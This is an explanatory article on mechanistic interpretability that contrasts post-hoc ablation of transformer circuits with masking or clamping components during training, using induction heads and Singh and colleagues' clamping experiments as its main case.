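# Masking circuits during training to find out what they contribute

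## Circuits, ablation and sudden learning

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and nobody designs the mechanisms that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. Much of it studies circuits, which are sets of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as repeating a name that appeared earlier in a text. Researchers usually test a circuit by post-hoc ablation, which means switching off its components in a fully trained network or in a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) and measuring what gets worse. Less commonly, they mask the circuit during training. They remove, fix or discourage it while the rest of the network is still learning, and compare the outcome with an ordinary training run.

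A much-studied example is the induction circuit, which forms early in the training of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the network as layers that read from and write to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its output. Layers pass information to each other only through the stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original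 token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it.

Two kinds of layer alternate. The MLP layers (small conventional networks) process each position separately. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. From the stream $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query, a key and a value:

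$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The three matrices come out of training. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at each position up to and including it, by a dot product, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$

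$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information it moves. The two are separable enough that one can record a head's attention pattern in one run of the model and force the same pattern in another.

### The induction circuit

If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, B is a good guess for the next token. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, A might be "Durs" and B "leys". An induction circuit predicts B using two attention heads in different layers.

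The first head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity across. The stream at B's position then encodes both that this token is B and that the one before it was A. The induction head is in a later layer, and its query at the second A encodes "A". Its key matrix reads what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B's position also encodes "A". Because the query and key match, the head attends to B, and its value and output matrices raise B's logit. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output feeds the second head's keys.

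The circuit needs two layers because induction requires an attention score that depends on the token *before* the attended one. In a single layer, the score between two positions can depend only on the tokens at those positions. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

The procedure works for any tokens A and B, so it also works on random strings. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measures prefix matching by giving the model a random sequence,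 usually of 50 tokens, followed by a copy of itself. The score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token right after its first occurrence. A score close to 1 means that almost all of the head's attention from the second copy goes to those tokens.

The two-head account fits small models well, but not perfectly. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a check on two-layer models without MLP layers. Redwood replaced each head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the loss from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. So the textbook description leaves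 out part of what the induction head does. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of another version of the circuit, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its *position*, and the induction head attends to the token after it.

### Switching components off afterwards

To ablate a component, researchers run the network as usual but overwrite that component's output, then measure how much the loss rises. The loss is the quantity that training reduces; for a language model, it is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps the later layers closer to the values they normally receive. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly drawn input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*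 (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant that raises the loss least, found by gradient descent.

The choice makes a large difference. Li and Janson separate two ways in which an ablation can hurt. It deletes information that later layers would have used, and it can also "spoof" those layers, by feeding them a value that belongs to a different input or that never occurred in training at all. Only the deletion says anything about the component's importance. They tested GPT-2-small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, where the right completion is "John". For the median component, the damage under the optimal constant was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. By their argument the excess is all spoofing, which suggests that many published zero-ablation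 figures overstate how much a component matters. (A network that trains with the replacement value in place can adapt to it, which changes the problem.)

Ablation is also a practical way to test a circuit's boundaries. Li and Janson treat circuit discovery as the search for a sparse subnetwork that suffices for a task, so ablating every connection outside it should preserve performance.

All of these methods leave the rest of the network unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this for the constant-value versions. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of the chosen variables with a constant and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In a trained network, those other mechanisms were learned with the component present throughout training.

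### The phase change

In-context learning is when a model uses examples or patterns in its input to solve a task, without changing its weights. Some researchers measure it by giving a model a few worked examples of a task and checking whether it can do the next one. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure that needs no particular task. Text gets easier to predict as a model sees more of it, so they subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th. The more negative the difference, the more the model gains from context.

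Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the gain from context was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) early on, jumped to about 0.4 within a narrow window, and stayed there for the rest of training, regardless of model size. The window lay at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump, the only stretch where it was not convex. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, a term that now covers any sudden drop in the loss, or sudden gain in an ability, after a stretch of little progress. The one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not go through a phase change.

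Individual predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the models got much better at predicting the "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Later work has pinned the timing down further. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence), and fitted the number of training tokens at which induction heads emerge:

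$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect. In a much simpler setting, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a toy model to 19 numbers. Three of them grow large and together amount to an induction head, and the loss falls as they grow.

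### Cause or common cause

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. They acknowledged that the timing does not establish this, because induction heads and in-context learning could appear together through a shared cause. One possible cause they suggested is that the network first learns to compose layers through the residual stream during the phase change. This would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that need two heads in sequence, and some of those other mechanisms could produce much of the in-context learning.

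The training data is another candidate. Aoyama and colleagues found that models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, and that the heads formed more weakly when fewer stretches of text contained a repeated pair of tokens. But repetitive text presumably also favors anything else that exploits repetition.

Two of Olsson and colleagues' experiments go beyond timing. In one they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction, by letting each head mix the previous position's key into the current one:

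$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$, a number between 0 and 1, is learned. With this "smeared key", one-layer models went through the phase change after all, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is evidence against the composition explanation, at least for small models, since a one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to compose with. It is weaker evidence against shared causes in general, because the smeared key gives every head access to the preceding token, which a head could use for more than induction.

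The other experiment was post-hoc ablation, which Olsson and colleagues ran only on small models, removing one head at a time. In models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads, and they regard this as strong causal evidence for those models. They claim less for small models with MLP layers, where the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret. In their main results, they set a head's output to zero but kept all attention patterns as they were in the intact model. A previous-token head contributes by changing the induction head's attention pattern. This procedure preserves that contribution, so a previous-token head can look unimportant even when the circuit could not run without it.

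It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond this measure of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt, whom Aoyama and colleagues cite, found that learning from a few worked examples is carried out by a different group of heads, which they call function-vector heads.

Even a flawless ablation of the finished model would not establish which components it needed during learning. The finished model may depend on a head that was not needed to learn the ability. If that head had been missing from the start, other components might have taken over its function, and the model might still have acquired the ability, perhaps later. A component could also help another one to form and then stop being used, in which case ablating it after training would not reveal its contribution.

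There is some evidence that the relevant heads do change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head in three models with about a billion active parameters at ten points in training. Induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, but the early and final sets shared only about a third of their combined members. Some strong early heads faded and others joined late. This figure needs some caution because the first public checkpoints for two of the models come after 2 billion and 20 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues considered OLMo, the family of one of the three models, unsuitable for studying emergence because its checkpoints probably start after the phase change. Still, if turnover near this scale is normal, ablating the final induction heads tests a largely different set of heads from those present when in-context learning appeared.

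Ablating a head in a checkpoint saved during the phase change shows that the model was using the head then, but the rest of the network had still developed alongside it. Testing whether in-context learning needs induction heads to develop requires a training run in which they never form, and researchers have since tried to produce such runs by training language models with copying suppressed.

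## What it means to mask a circuit during training

The most direct way to keep a component out of a training run is to overwrite its output every time the network runs. Suppose the component produces an activation $a$. The researcher chooses a replacement value $v$ and a mask $m$, and the rest of the network receives

$$\tilde a = (1-m)\,a + m\,v$$

The network runs as usual when $m=0$ and receives $v$ when $m=1$, regardless of what the component computed. The mask has one value for each entry of the activation, so it can replace some entries and leave the others unchanged.

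Post-hoc ablation applies this formula to weights that no longer change. Clamping, one kind of masking during training, applies it at every step, so the network makes its predictions and updates its weights with the replacement in place. With any such masking, the masked run should differ from the ordinary run only in the intervention, so ideally both start from the same random weights and use the same data in the same order.

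### Why the overwritten component stops learning

For each weight, training computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Under the mask, the gradient for a weight $\theta$ is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde a}\left[(1-m)\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta} + m\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta}\right] + \text{contributions that bypass } \tilde a$$

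When $m=1$, the first term in the bracket is zero. Changing $\theta$ may still change $a$, but nothing downstream receives $a$, so the change doesn't affect the loss. If $v$ is a constant, the second term is zero as well. A component that can affect the loss only through $a$ therefore keeps its random initial weights for the whole run, except that weight decay, if used, shrinks them slightly at each step.

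Many components affect the loss through more than one path, so masking one path may not stop them from learning. Overwriting a head's attention pattern cuts off the gradient to its query and key matrices, but its value and output matrices keep learning because the head still moves information under the imposed pattern. Stopping the whole head from learning requires overwriting its output. Overwriting the pattern can also affect earlier components. An induction head with an imposed pattern passes no gradient through its keys to the previous-token head, which loses the main signal that would make it form.

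The replacement value $v$ determines what the experiment measures. If $v=0$, the network has to learn without the component. If $v$ is the output of a perfectly working circuit, the network has that circuit's function from the first training step, and the loss curve reflects only how the other parts develop. The "spoofing" that Li and Janson describe is probably less of a problem here than in post-hoc ablation, at least for a constant $v$, because the later layers train on that value and can learn to discount it.

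### A cache of values and a cache mask

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) implemented clamping in a framework they call artificial optogenetics, after the neuroscience technique of using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. The code uses JAX, a Python library that computes gradients automatically.

Their network function takes an input and returns a prediction, as usual, but it can also return every intermediate activation in a nested structure organised by layer and head. It accepts two further arguments of the same shape as that structure. `cache` holds replacement values, and `cache_mask` holds true or false for each of them. Wherever the mask is true, the function uses the cached value instead of the one it has just computed. This replacement rule is the formula above with $m$ restricted to 0 and 1.

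Olsson and colleagues' ablation, which removes heads but preserves attention patterns, takes two runs of the model in this framework. The first run records all activations. The researcher then creates a cache of zeros and a mask set to false everywhere. For every attention pattern she wants to preserve, she copies the recorded pattern into the cache and sets its mask to true. For every head she wants to remove, she leaves the zeros in the cache and sets the mask on the head's output to true. The second run uses this cache and mask and gives the ablated loss. To clamp activations during training, she passes a cache and mask into the function at every training step, and JAX differentiates through the whole computation, including the replacements.

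The replacement values can depend on the input, and even on the model's current weights. Singh and colleagues' model is a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. It receives two images, each followed by a label, then a third image of the same class as one of the first two, and must output the third image's label. The correct label can be in either of two places, so a perfect induction attention pattern depends on the input, while a perfect previous-token pattern is always the same.

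The clamp for perfect copying also uses a replacement value $v$ that depends on the weights. It sets the output logit of each label in the sequence to the induction head's pre-softmax score for that label, and all other logits to minus one billion. Since $v$ is computed from the head's queries and keys, $\partial v/\partial\theta$ is not zero, and the query and key matrices learn through the replacement value. This is deliberate, because the clamp is meant to keep copying perfect while the matching is still developing.

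A standard training run in this setting took about 7 minutes on a 2018 laptop. Clamped runs needed more computation per step, because some clamps require several passes through the network, but they took less time overall because they converged sooner. In 2024, Singh and colleagues were unsure whether the main interpretability libraries, all built on PyTorch, could overwrite activations during training and still compute the right gradients. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, mentions two newer JAX libraries, penzai and mishax.

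Choosing the right activation is harder than implementing the formula, which takes only a line or two of code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a hook (the code that intercepts an activation) in the wrong place can ablate the wrong quantity. This mistake takes longer to fix in a masked run, because the model has to be trained again.

### Ablation rise, training gap and progress measure

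Let $L(\theta,m)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ under mask $m$, and let $\theta_T$ and $\tilde\theta_T$ be the final weights of the ordinary and the masked run. Post-hoc ablation measures

$$R = L(\theta_T,1) - L(\theta_T,0),$$

the rise in loss when a network that learned with the component has to run without it. Masking during training measures

$$G = L(\tilde\theta_T,1) - L(\theta_T,0),$$

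the gap between a network that learned without the component and one that learned with it.

The difference between them is $R-G = L(\theta_T,1) - L(\tilde\theta_T,1)$. Both networks lack the component, so $R-G$ is the benefit of having learned without it. The interesting part of this benefit is usually compensation, in which other components take over the masked function. Some of the benefit may instead come from later layers adjusting to an odd replacement value.

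Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, draw the same distinction and add that post-hoc ablation can mislead even about the trained network. A component may look essential because it is entangled with other features, even though the network could do without it if they were not entangled. But $R$ is often what a researcher wants. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) zeroes groups of heads in reasoning models to find out how removing the whole group changes benchmark performance. The paper describes this as an intentionally aggressive removal test, and describes mean or counterfactual replacement as often preferable for reconstructing a minimal circuit.

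$R$ and $G$ are easier to interpret as losses than as accuracies. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* points out that accuracy has a floor and is coarse near its ceiling. Two interventions of very different severity can therefore produce the same accuracy.

A progress measure is a quantity $q(\theta_t)$ computed on successive checkpoints of an ordinary, unmasked training run, such as the attention an induction head gives to the correct label minus the attention it gives to the wrong one. The measure can include an ablation at each checkpoint, but Singh and colleagues argue that it is still correlational, because the growth of the measured quantity may or may not influence how the rest of the network learns.

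When the perfect induction pattern was imposed on each checkpoint of an ordinary run, the loss across checkpoints still dropped suddenly, but when it was imposed throughout training, the loss declined smoothly from the start. In the ordinary run, the weights that copy the label had developed while the head feeding them did not yet attend to the right place. Perfecting the pattern at a checkpoint does not change how those weights had developed.

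Progress measures are still useful and are often all that is available. They need only saved checkpoints and forward passes, whereas Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per training step. Progress measures can also reveal things that are not visible in the final model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a period of training when language models score below chance. Ablations at those checkpoints showed that copying a repeated name was already harmful, while the computation that later suppresses it was still weak.

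### An additive example

The three quantities can come apart even in a network with two weights. Let the output be $u+v$, where $v$ is now a trainable part and no longer a replacement value. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-u-v)^2$$

Both parts start at 0, and $u$ learns three times as fast as $v$. In continuous time,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 3\,(1-u-v), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 1-u-v$$

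Since $u$ always grows three times as fast as $v$, it is always three times as large. Learning stops when the sum reaches 1, at $u=0.75$ and $v=0.25$, where the loss is 0.

Removing $u$ from this trained network leaves an output of 0.25 and a loss of $\tfrac12(0.75)^2 \approx 0.28$, more than half of the initial loss of 0.5. If $u$ is instead held at 0 throughout training, the other part follows $dv/dt = 1-v$, so $v = 1-e^{-t}$, which approaches 1, and the loss again approaches 0. The error shrinks as $e^{-t}$, compared with $e^{-4t}$ in the ordinary run, so the masked run takes four times as long to reach any given loss.

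So $R$ is 0.28 because the trained network relies heavily on $u$, and $G$ is 0 because training could solve the task without $u$. A progress measure does not reveal this difference. The size of $u$ climbs from 0 to 0.75 exactly in step with the shrinking error, and someone who saw only that curve might well conclude that the loss could not have fallen without $u$.

Removing $v$ from the trained network increases the loss by only about 0.03, a ninth of the increase from removing $u$, although either part could have learned the whole task alone. The ninefold difference comes entirely from the learning rates. The replacement value matters too. If the experimenter fixes $u$ at 1 instead of 0, the error is zero from the start and $v$ learns nothing.

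This example favors compensation because $v$ can do everything $u$ does. If the output were the product $uv$, fixing $u$ at 0 would keep the output at 0, $v$ would receive no gradient, and the loss would stay at 0.5.

Attention heads can behave much as in the additive case. Singh and colleagues' model has eight heads in its second layer. When they switched off all but one particular head after training, accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels. When they trained a new network with only that head active in the second layer, it reached near-perfect accuracy, but later than the full network.

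### Other places to intervene

Clamping acts on activations. Researchers have also intervened on weights, gradients, attention patterns, the loss and the data. These interventions differ in how much of the component they leave working.

| Intervention | Output of the component | Learning in the component | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp an activation | $v$ takes its place | Stops, so far as it depends on that activation | Other components take over |
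| Freeze weights | Still responds to its inputs | Stops | Other layers adapt to the frozen computation |
| Mask gradients | Unchanged in the forward pass | Stops for the chosen data | The component learns the function from other data |
| Penalize an attention pattern | Shifts away from the pattern | Continues, with an added push | Any solution that avoids the measured pattern |
| Mask the loss | Unchanged in the forward pass | Continues, without the chosen predictions | The circuit forms because it is useful elsewhere |
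| Reorder or reweight data | Unchanged in the forward pass | Continues at a different pace | The circuit forms earlier, later or not at all |

Singh and colleagues decided against freezing weights to supply a finished component, though that looks like the natural way to do it. They explain the decision with an experiment on three networks, which were trained from different random seeds and all formed induction circuits. They then trained a second layer from one of those seeds on top of the finished first layer from each network in turn. All three first layers worked, but the second layer learned much faster on the one from its own seed.

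A first layer can write its result into many different subspaces of the residual stream, and which one it uses depends on the initial weights. Some frozen first layers therefore fit a given untrained second layer better than others, so the experiment mixes the benefit of a working first layer with the benefit of a good fit. Clamping avoids much of this problem by specifying what the component does (such as putting all attention on the previous token) rather than its weights. A frozen component also still passes gradients back to earlier layers, which can learn to use it, whereas an activation clamped to a constant $v$ passes back none.

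One can also block the gradient and leave the forward pass alone. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace an activation $a$ with

$$g\,a + (1-g)\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, the stop-gradient operation, returns its input unchanged but treats it as a constant when the gradient is computed. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction is the same for every $g$. Only the gradient through $a$ changes, by a factor of $g$. Setting $g=0$ blocks the same gradient as setting $m=1$ in the clamping formula, but the component's output still reaches the rest of the network.

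Gradient masking alone therefore does not show how a network learns without a component. Cloud and colleagues vary $g$ with the data to choose in advance which part of a network learns what, and in some applications they delete one of those parts after training.

The other interventions target a behavior and can leave open which components produce it. Chen and colleagues worked with BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads come to attend from a word to its grammatical neighbors, such as from a noun to its adjective. They added a penalty on this attention to the ordinary loss:

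$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses this attention and a negative one promotes it.

All the heads keep working and learning under this penalty. It discourages one attention pattern, but grammatical information may still travel by another route, such as through an intermediate word. The penalty also requires a definition of the pattern that a program can check across the training data, which in this case comes from an automatic parser, but it is easy to switch off midway through training. In one run, $\lambda$ went from 0.001 to 0 after 3,000 steps.

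Loss masking changes what the network gains from the circuit and does not touch the circuit directly. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a language model with a billion parameters and dropped from the loss every token that completes a repeated pair. If A B occurs and later A B again, the second B does not count. With $U$ as the set of remaining positions, the loss is

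$$L = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The masking removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. These tokens all stay in the input, so the network can still attend to repeated text and use it for predictions that count toward the loss. Near-copies also still count toward the loss unless the rule covers them. For example, a token with a leading space has a different identity from the same token without one, so the network can get some practice at copying from such pairs. Consistent with this, induction-like attention weakened but did not disappear. Twelve of the 128 heads in the ordinary run scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point in training, compared with one in the masked run.

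Training on a third fewer predictions could have effects of its own, so Şahin and colleagues also trained a control run that dropped the same number of positions at random. After 5,000 steps, the control run repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary run and 13.3% for the run without repeated pairs. The choice of positions therefore caused the difference in copying, at least over that part of training.

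Changing the training data can speed up a circuit's formation or hold it back. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) speeds up a circuit by choosing which examples make up the first 1.2 billion tokens, then returning to ordinary sampling. The ordinary run uses the same examples overall, so the comparison isolates the effect of their order. Şahin and colleagues also describe work by Wang and Murfet, who found that reweighting particular tokens in a very small language model can accelerate, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

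Clamping and freezing require the researcher to name the components in advance, which is difficult when the circuit has not formed yet. *What Should Data Teach?* reports that the top-ranked heads change while a circuit is forming, though the relation between their roles stays the same. The turnover that Xu measured continues after formation. Masking the heads that matter at the end of an ordinary run may therefore do little to prevent the function, since it could form in other heads from the start. Penalties and loss masking avoid this problem, but they give up control over exactly what the network is missing.

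### Dropout, pruning and lottery tickets

Several standard techniques also remove parts of a network, but for other purposes. Dropout sets a new random selection of units to zero at each training step and uses the whole network once training is over. In the formula, $v$ is 0 and $m$ is random. Each unit is present and learns in a large share of the steps, so the network never has to develop without a particular function. If anything, dropout encourages several units to learn the same thing. Singh and colleagues note that their model developed redundant induction heads even without dropout.

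Pruning removes the weights or heads that a trained network needs least, usually to make it smaller. Further training after pruning differs from a masked run because it starts from weights that developed while the pruned parts were present. Cloud and colleagues cite a finding by Lo and others that models pruned to remove a concept relearn it very quickly. That is evidence about how easily a trained network recovers a function, but a network that never had the function could be much slower to learn it.

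Frankle and Carbin's lottery-ticket experiment is the closest to masking a circuit. They prune a trained network, reset the surviving weights to their initial values and train again, keeping the pruned connections at zero throughout. This is formally a masked run, but they choose the mask to find a small subnetwork that can still learn the task, and the removed connections need not share a function. Cloud and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others that falls between the two. Zhang's group learns a weight mask for a particular capability, transfers the resulting subnetwork to a randomly initialised model and trains it as if from scratch. With a suitable mask, a vision model learns to recognise objects by shape instead of texture.

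## Isolating the parts of one circuit: clamping experiments on induction heads

The parts of an induction circuit work in series. The induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head has written to the residual stream, and finding the right position does not help until the induction head can copy the token there. A product is therefore a better small model of the circuit than a sum, in which either part can learn the task without the other. Singh and colleagues used a product model to plan their clamping experiments.

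### Three factors in series

Their model multiplies three vectors, but single numbers are enough to show how it behaves. Let the output be $abc$ and the target 1:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-abc)^2$$

In continuous time,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

and the equations for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. How fast $a$ learns therefore depends on how large $b$ and $c$ already are.

Suppose all three factors start at 0.01. They stay equal, and while their product is small, each follows $dx/dt = x^2$, which gives $x = 1/(100-t)$. At $t=90$ each factor is still only 0.1, the product is 0.001, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.499. The factors reach 0.5 at about $t=98$ and 0.9 at about $t=99.5$, when the loss is below 0.04. Most of the drop in loss therefore happens within about two time units, after nearly 100 with almost no visible change.

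If $c$ is clamped to 1, the other two factors follow $dx/dt \approx x$ at first, so they grow exponentially and get close to 1 after about $\ln 100 = 4.6$ time units. The loss still plateaus, but the plateau is more than twenty times shorter. If $b$ and $c$ are both clamped to 1, the equation becomes $da/dt = 1-a$, so $a = 1-0.99\,e^{-t}$. The error shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, and the loss falls fastest at the start.

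Clamping $c$ to 0 stops all learning, as fixing $u$ at 0 did in the product $uv$. This shows that $c$ is necessary for the task, but not how $a$ and $b$ develop. To study the other parts of a series, a researcher has to supply the clamped part in its finished form.

The plateau occurs because training starts near $a=b=c=0$, where all three gradients are zero. Singh and colleagues prove that this is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Raising all three factors from 0 to $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by only about $\varepsilon^3$, which is one millionth for $\varepsilon=0.01$. With two factors, the loss would fall by about $\varepsilon^2$. More factors make the saddle harder to escape. For example, a fourth factor starting at 0.01 would lengthen the plateau from 100 time units to about 5,000.

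This suggests that researchers can test one piece of a real circuit by supplying everything else and looking at the loss during training. If the loss falls in a smooth exponential curve, the piece probably behaves like a single factor. If the loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, the piece probably contains at least two parts that delay each other's learning.

### The task and its five steps

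Singh and colleagues applied this test to their two-layer image-labelling transformer, which has eight heads in each layer. A typical input is A 0 B 1 A, where letters stand for images and digits for labels, and the correct output is 0. The images come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and a pretrained image network with fixed weights turns each one into a vector. Most experiments use 50 character classes, with one image each, and five possible labels. Each sequence pairs images with labels at random, so the transformer cannot store the pairings in its weights and has to read them from the sequence.

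In the ordinary run, the loss first settles at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The network gives equal probability to the two labels it has just seen, so it is right half the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. Then the loss drops suddenly and accuracy reaches 99.99%. The network also does well on 100 classes it never saw in training and on pairs of labels that never occurred together, so it has learned a general procedure rather than merely memorising the 78,400 training sequences.

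Singh and colleagues break the procedure into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. This head copies the previous token into the residual stream at the current position.
3. The induction head in the second layer reads its query, key and value from the right subspaces of the residual stream. The query comes from the current token, the key from what the first-layer head wrote, and the value from the attended token or from other first-layer heads.
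4. The induction head matches the query to the same key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

Step 3 is part of both matching and copying. Reading queries and keys belongs to matching, along with steps 1, 2 and 4, while reading values belongs to copying, along with step 5.

### The clamps and their loss curves

All the runs that isolate these steps use a network with one active head in its second layer. This network still learns the task through a phase change.

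Singh and colleagues supplied step 1, the easiest to supply, by fixing one first-layer head so that it put all its attention on the previous token. The loss curve kept much the same shape, with a plateau and then a drop. Fixing several heads this way only moved the drop slightly earlier or later, but fixing all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying, which they cannot do when their attention is fixed on the previous token.

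Ablations of the trained network, with all its second-layer heads active, fit this explanation. Three of the first-layer heads attend to the previous token. Removing them while preserving the second layer's attention patterns left accuracy at 99.85%, so they affect accuracy almost entirely through those patterns. Removing the other five heads in the same way cut accuracy to 34%. Removing those five while preserving the second layer's value vectors instead left accuracy at 99.3%, so they contribute mainly to what the induction heads copy. Clamping all eight heads supplies previous-token attention but also removes something the induction heads use for copying.

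Supplying steps 1 and 2 together requires two passes through the second layer. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the second layer first receives A A 0 B A, which is what perfect previous-token heads would deliver. The three middle positions each hold the token before them. The first position keeps its own token because nothing precedes it, and the last keeps its own because it provides the query. The framework stores the attention pattern from this pass. In the second pass, the second layer applies the stored pattern to the original sequence. The query A matches the key at the second position, so the head picks up the label 0 there. The query also matches the first and last positions, but these hold images, and the head can learn to ignore their values. With this clamp, the phase change lasted about 75,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 in the unclamped run.

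These lengths are probably counts of sequences. A standard run covers a million sequences in batches of 32, which is only about 31,000 weight updates.

Singh and colleagues supplied the whole matching operation by setting the induction head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else, so the model only had to learn copying. They supplied copying with the clamp that turns the head's raw attention scores into output logits. They also combined this clamp with the first-layer clamp, which left the model to learn how to read and match queries and keys.

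| Supplied in finished form | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Phase change of about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention (step 1) | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| First layer (steps 1 and 2) | Steps 3 to 5 | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying (step 5 and the value part of step 3) | Steps 1, 2 and 4, and the query and key part of step 3 | Small plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
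| First layer and copying | Step 4 and the query and key part of step 3 | Closer to exponential |
| Matching (steps 1, 2 and 4, and the query and key part of step 3) | Step 5 and the value part of step 3 | Smooth exponential |

### Three subcircuits

Copying passes the test from the product model, because the loss falls smoothly when everything else is in place. The comparison of queries with keys more or less passes too. When only copying is supplied, however, the loss still plateaus and then drops, so the first layer and the comparison must still depend on each other. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits produce the phase change: the first layer (steps 1 and 2), query-key matching (step 4 and part of step 3) and copying (step 5 and the rest of step 3). The result held across five random initialisations.

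The evidence that the first layer is a single unit is weaker than the evidence for matching and copying. No clamp tests it directly by supplying matching and copying and leaving only the first layer to learn. Such a clamp would be hard to build. Imposing the finished attention pattern cuts the first layer off from the loss, while a matching step that used the first layer's output would have to read it from a particular subspace, and nobody can say in advance which one.

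The fall from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations is also hard to attribute to one cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their first-layer clamp makes the task a bit easier. In an ordinary network, the current token and the copied previous token are added together in one vector, and the second layer has to separate them. Under the clamp, the second layer receives them in separate passes. Supplying step 1 alone had changed very little, so part of the speed-up could come from this separation rather than from having a finished first layer. The copying clamp also makes the task easier, because it rules out every label not in the sequence.

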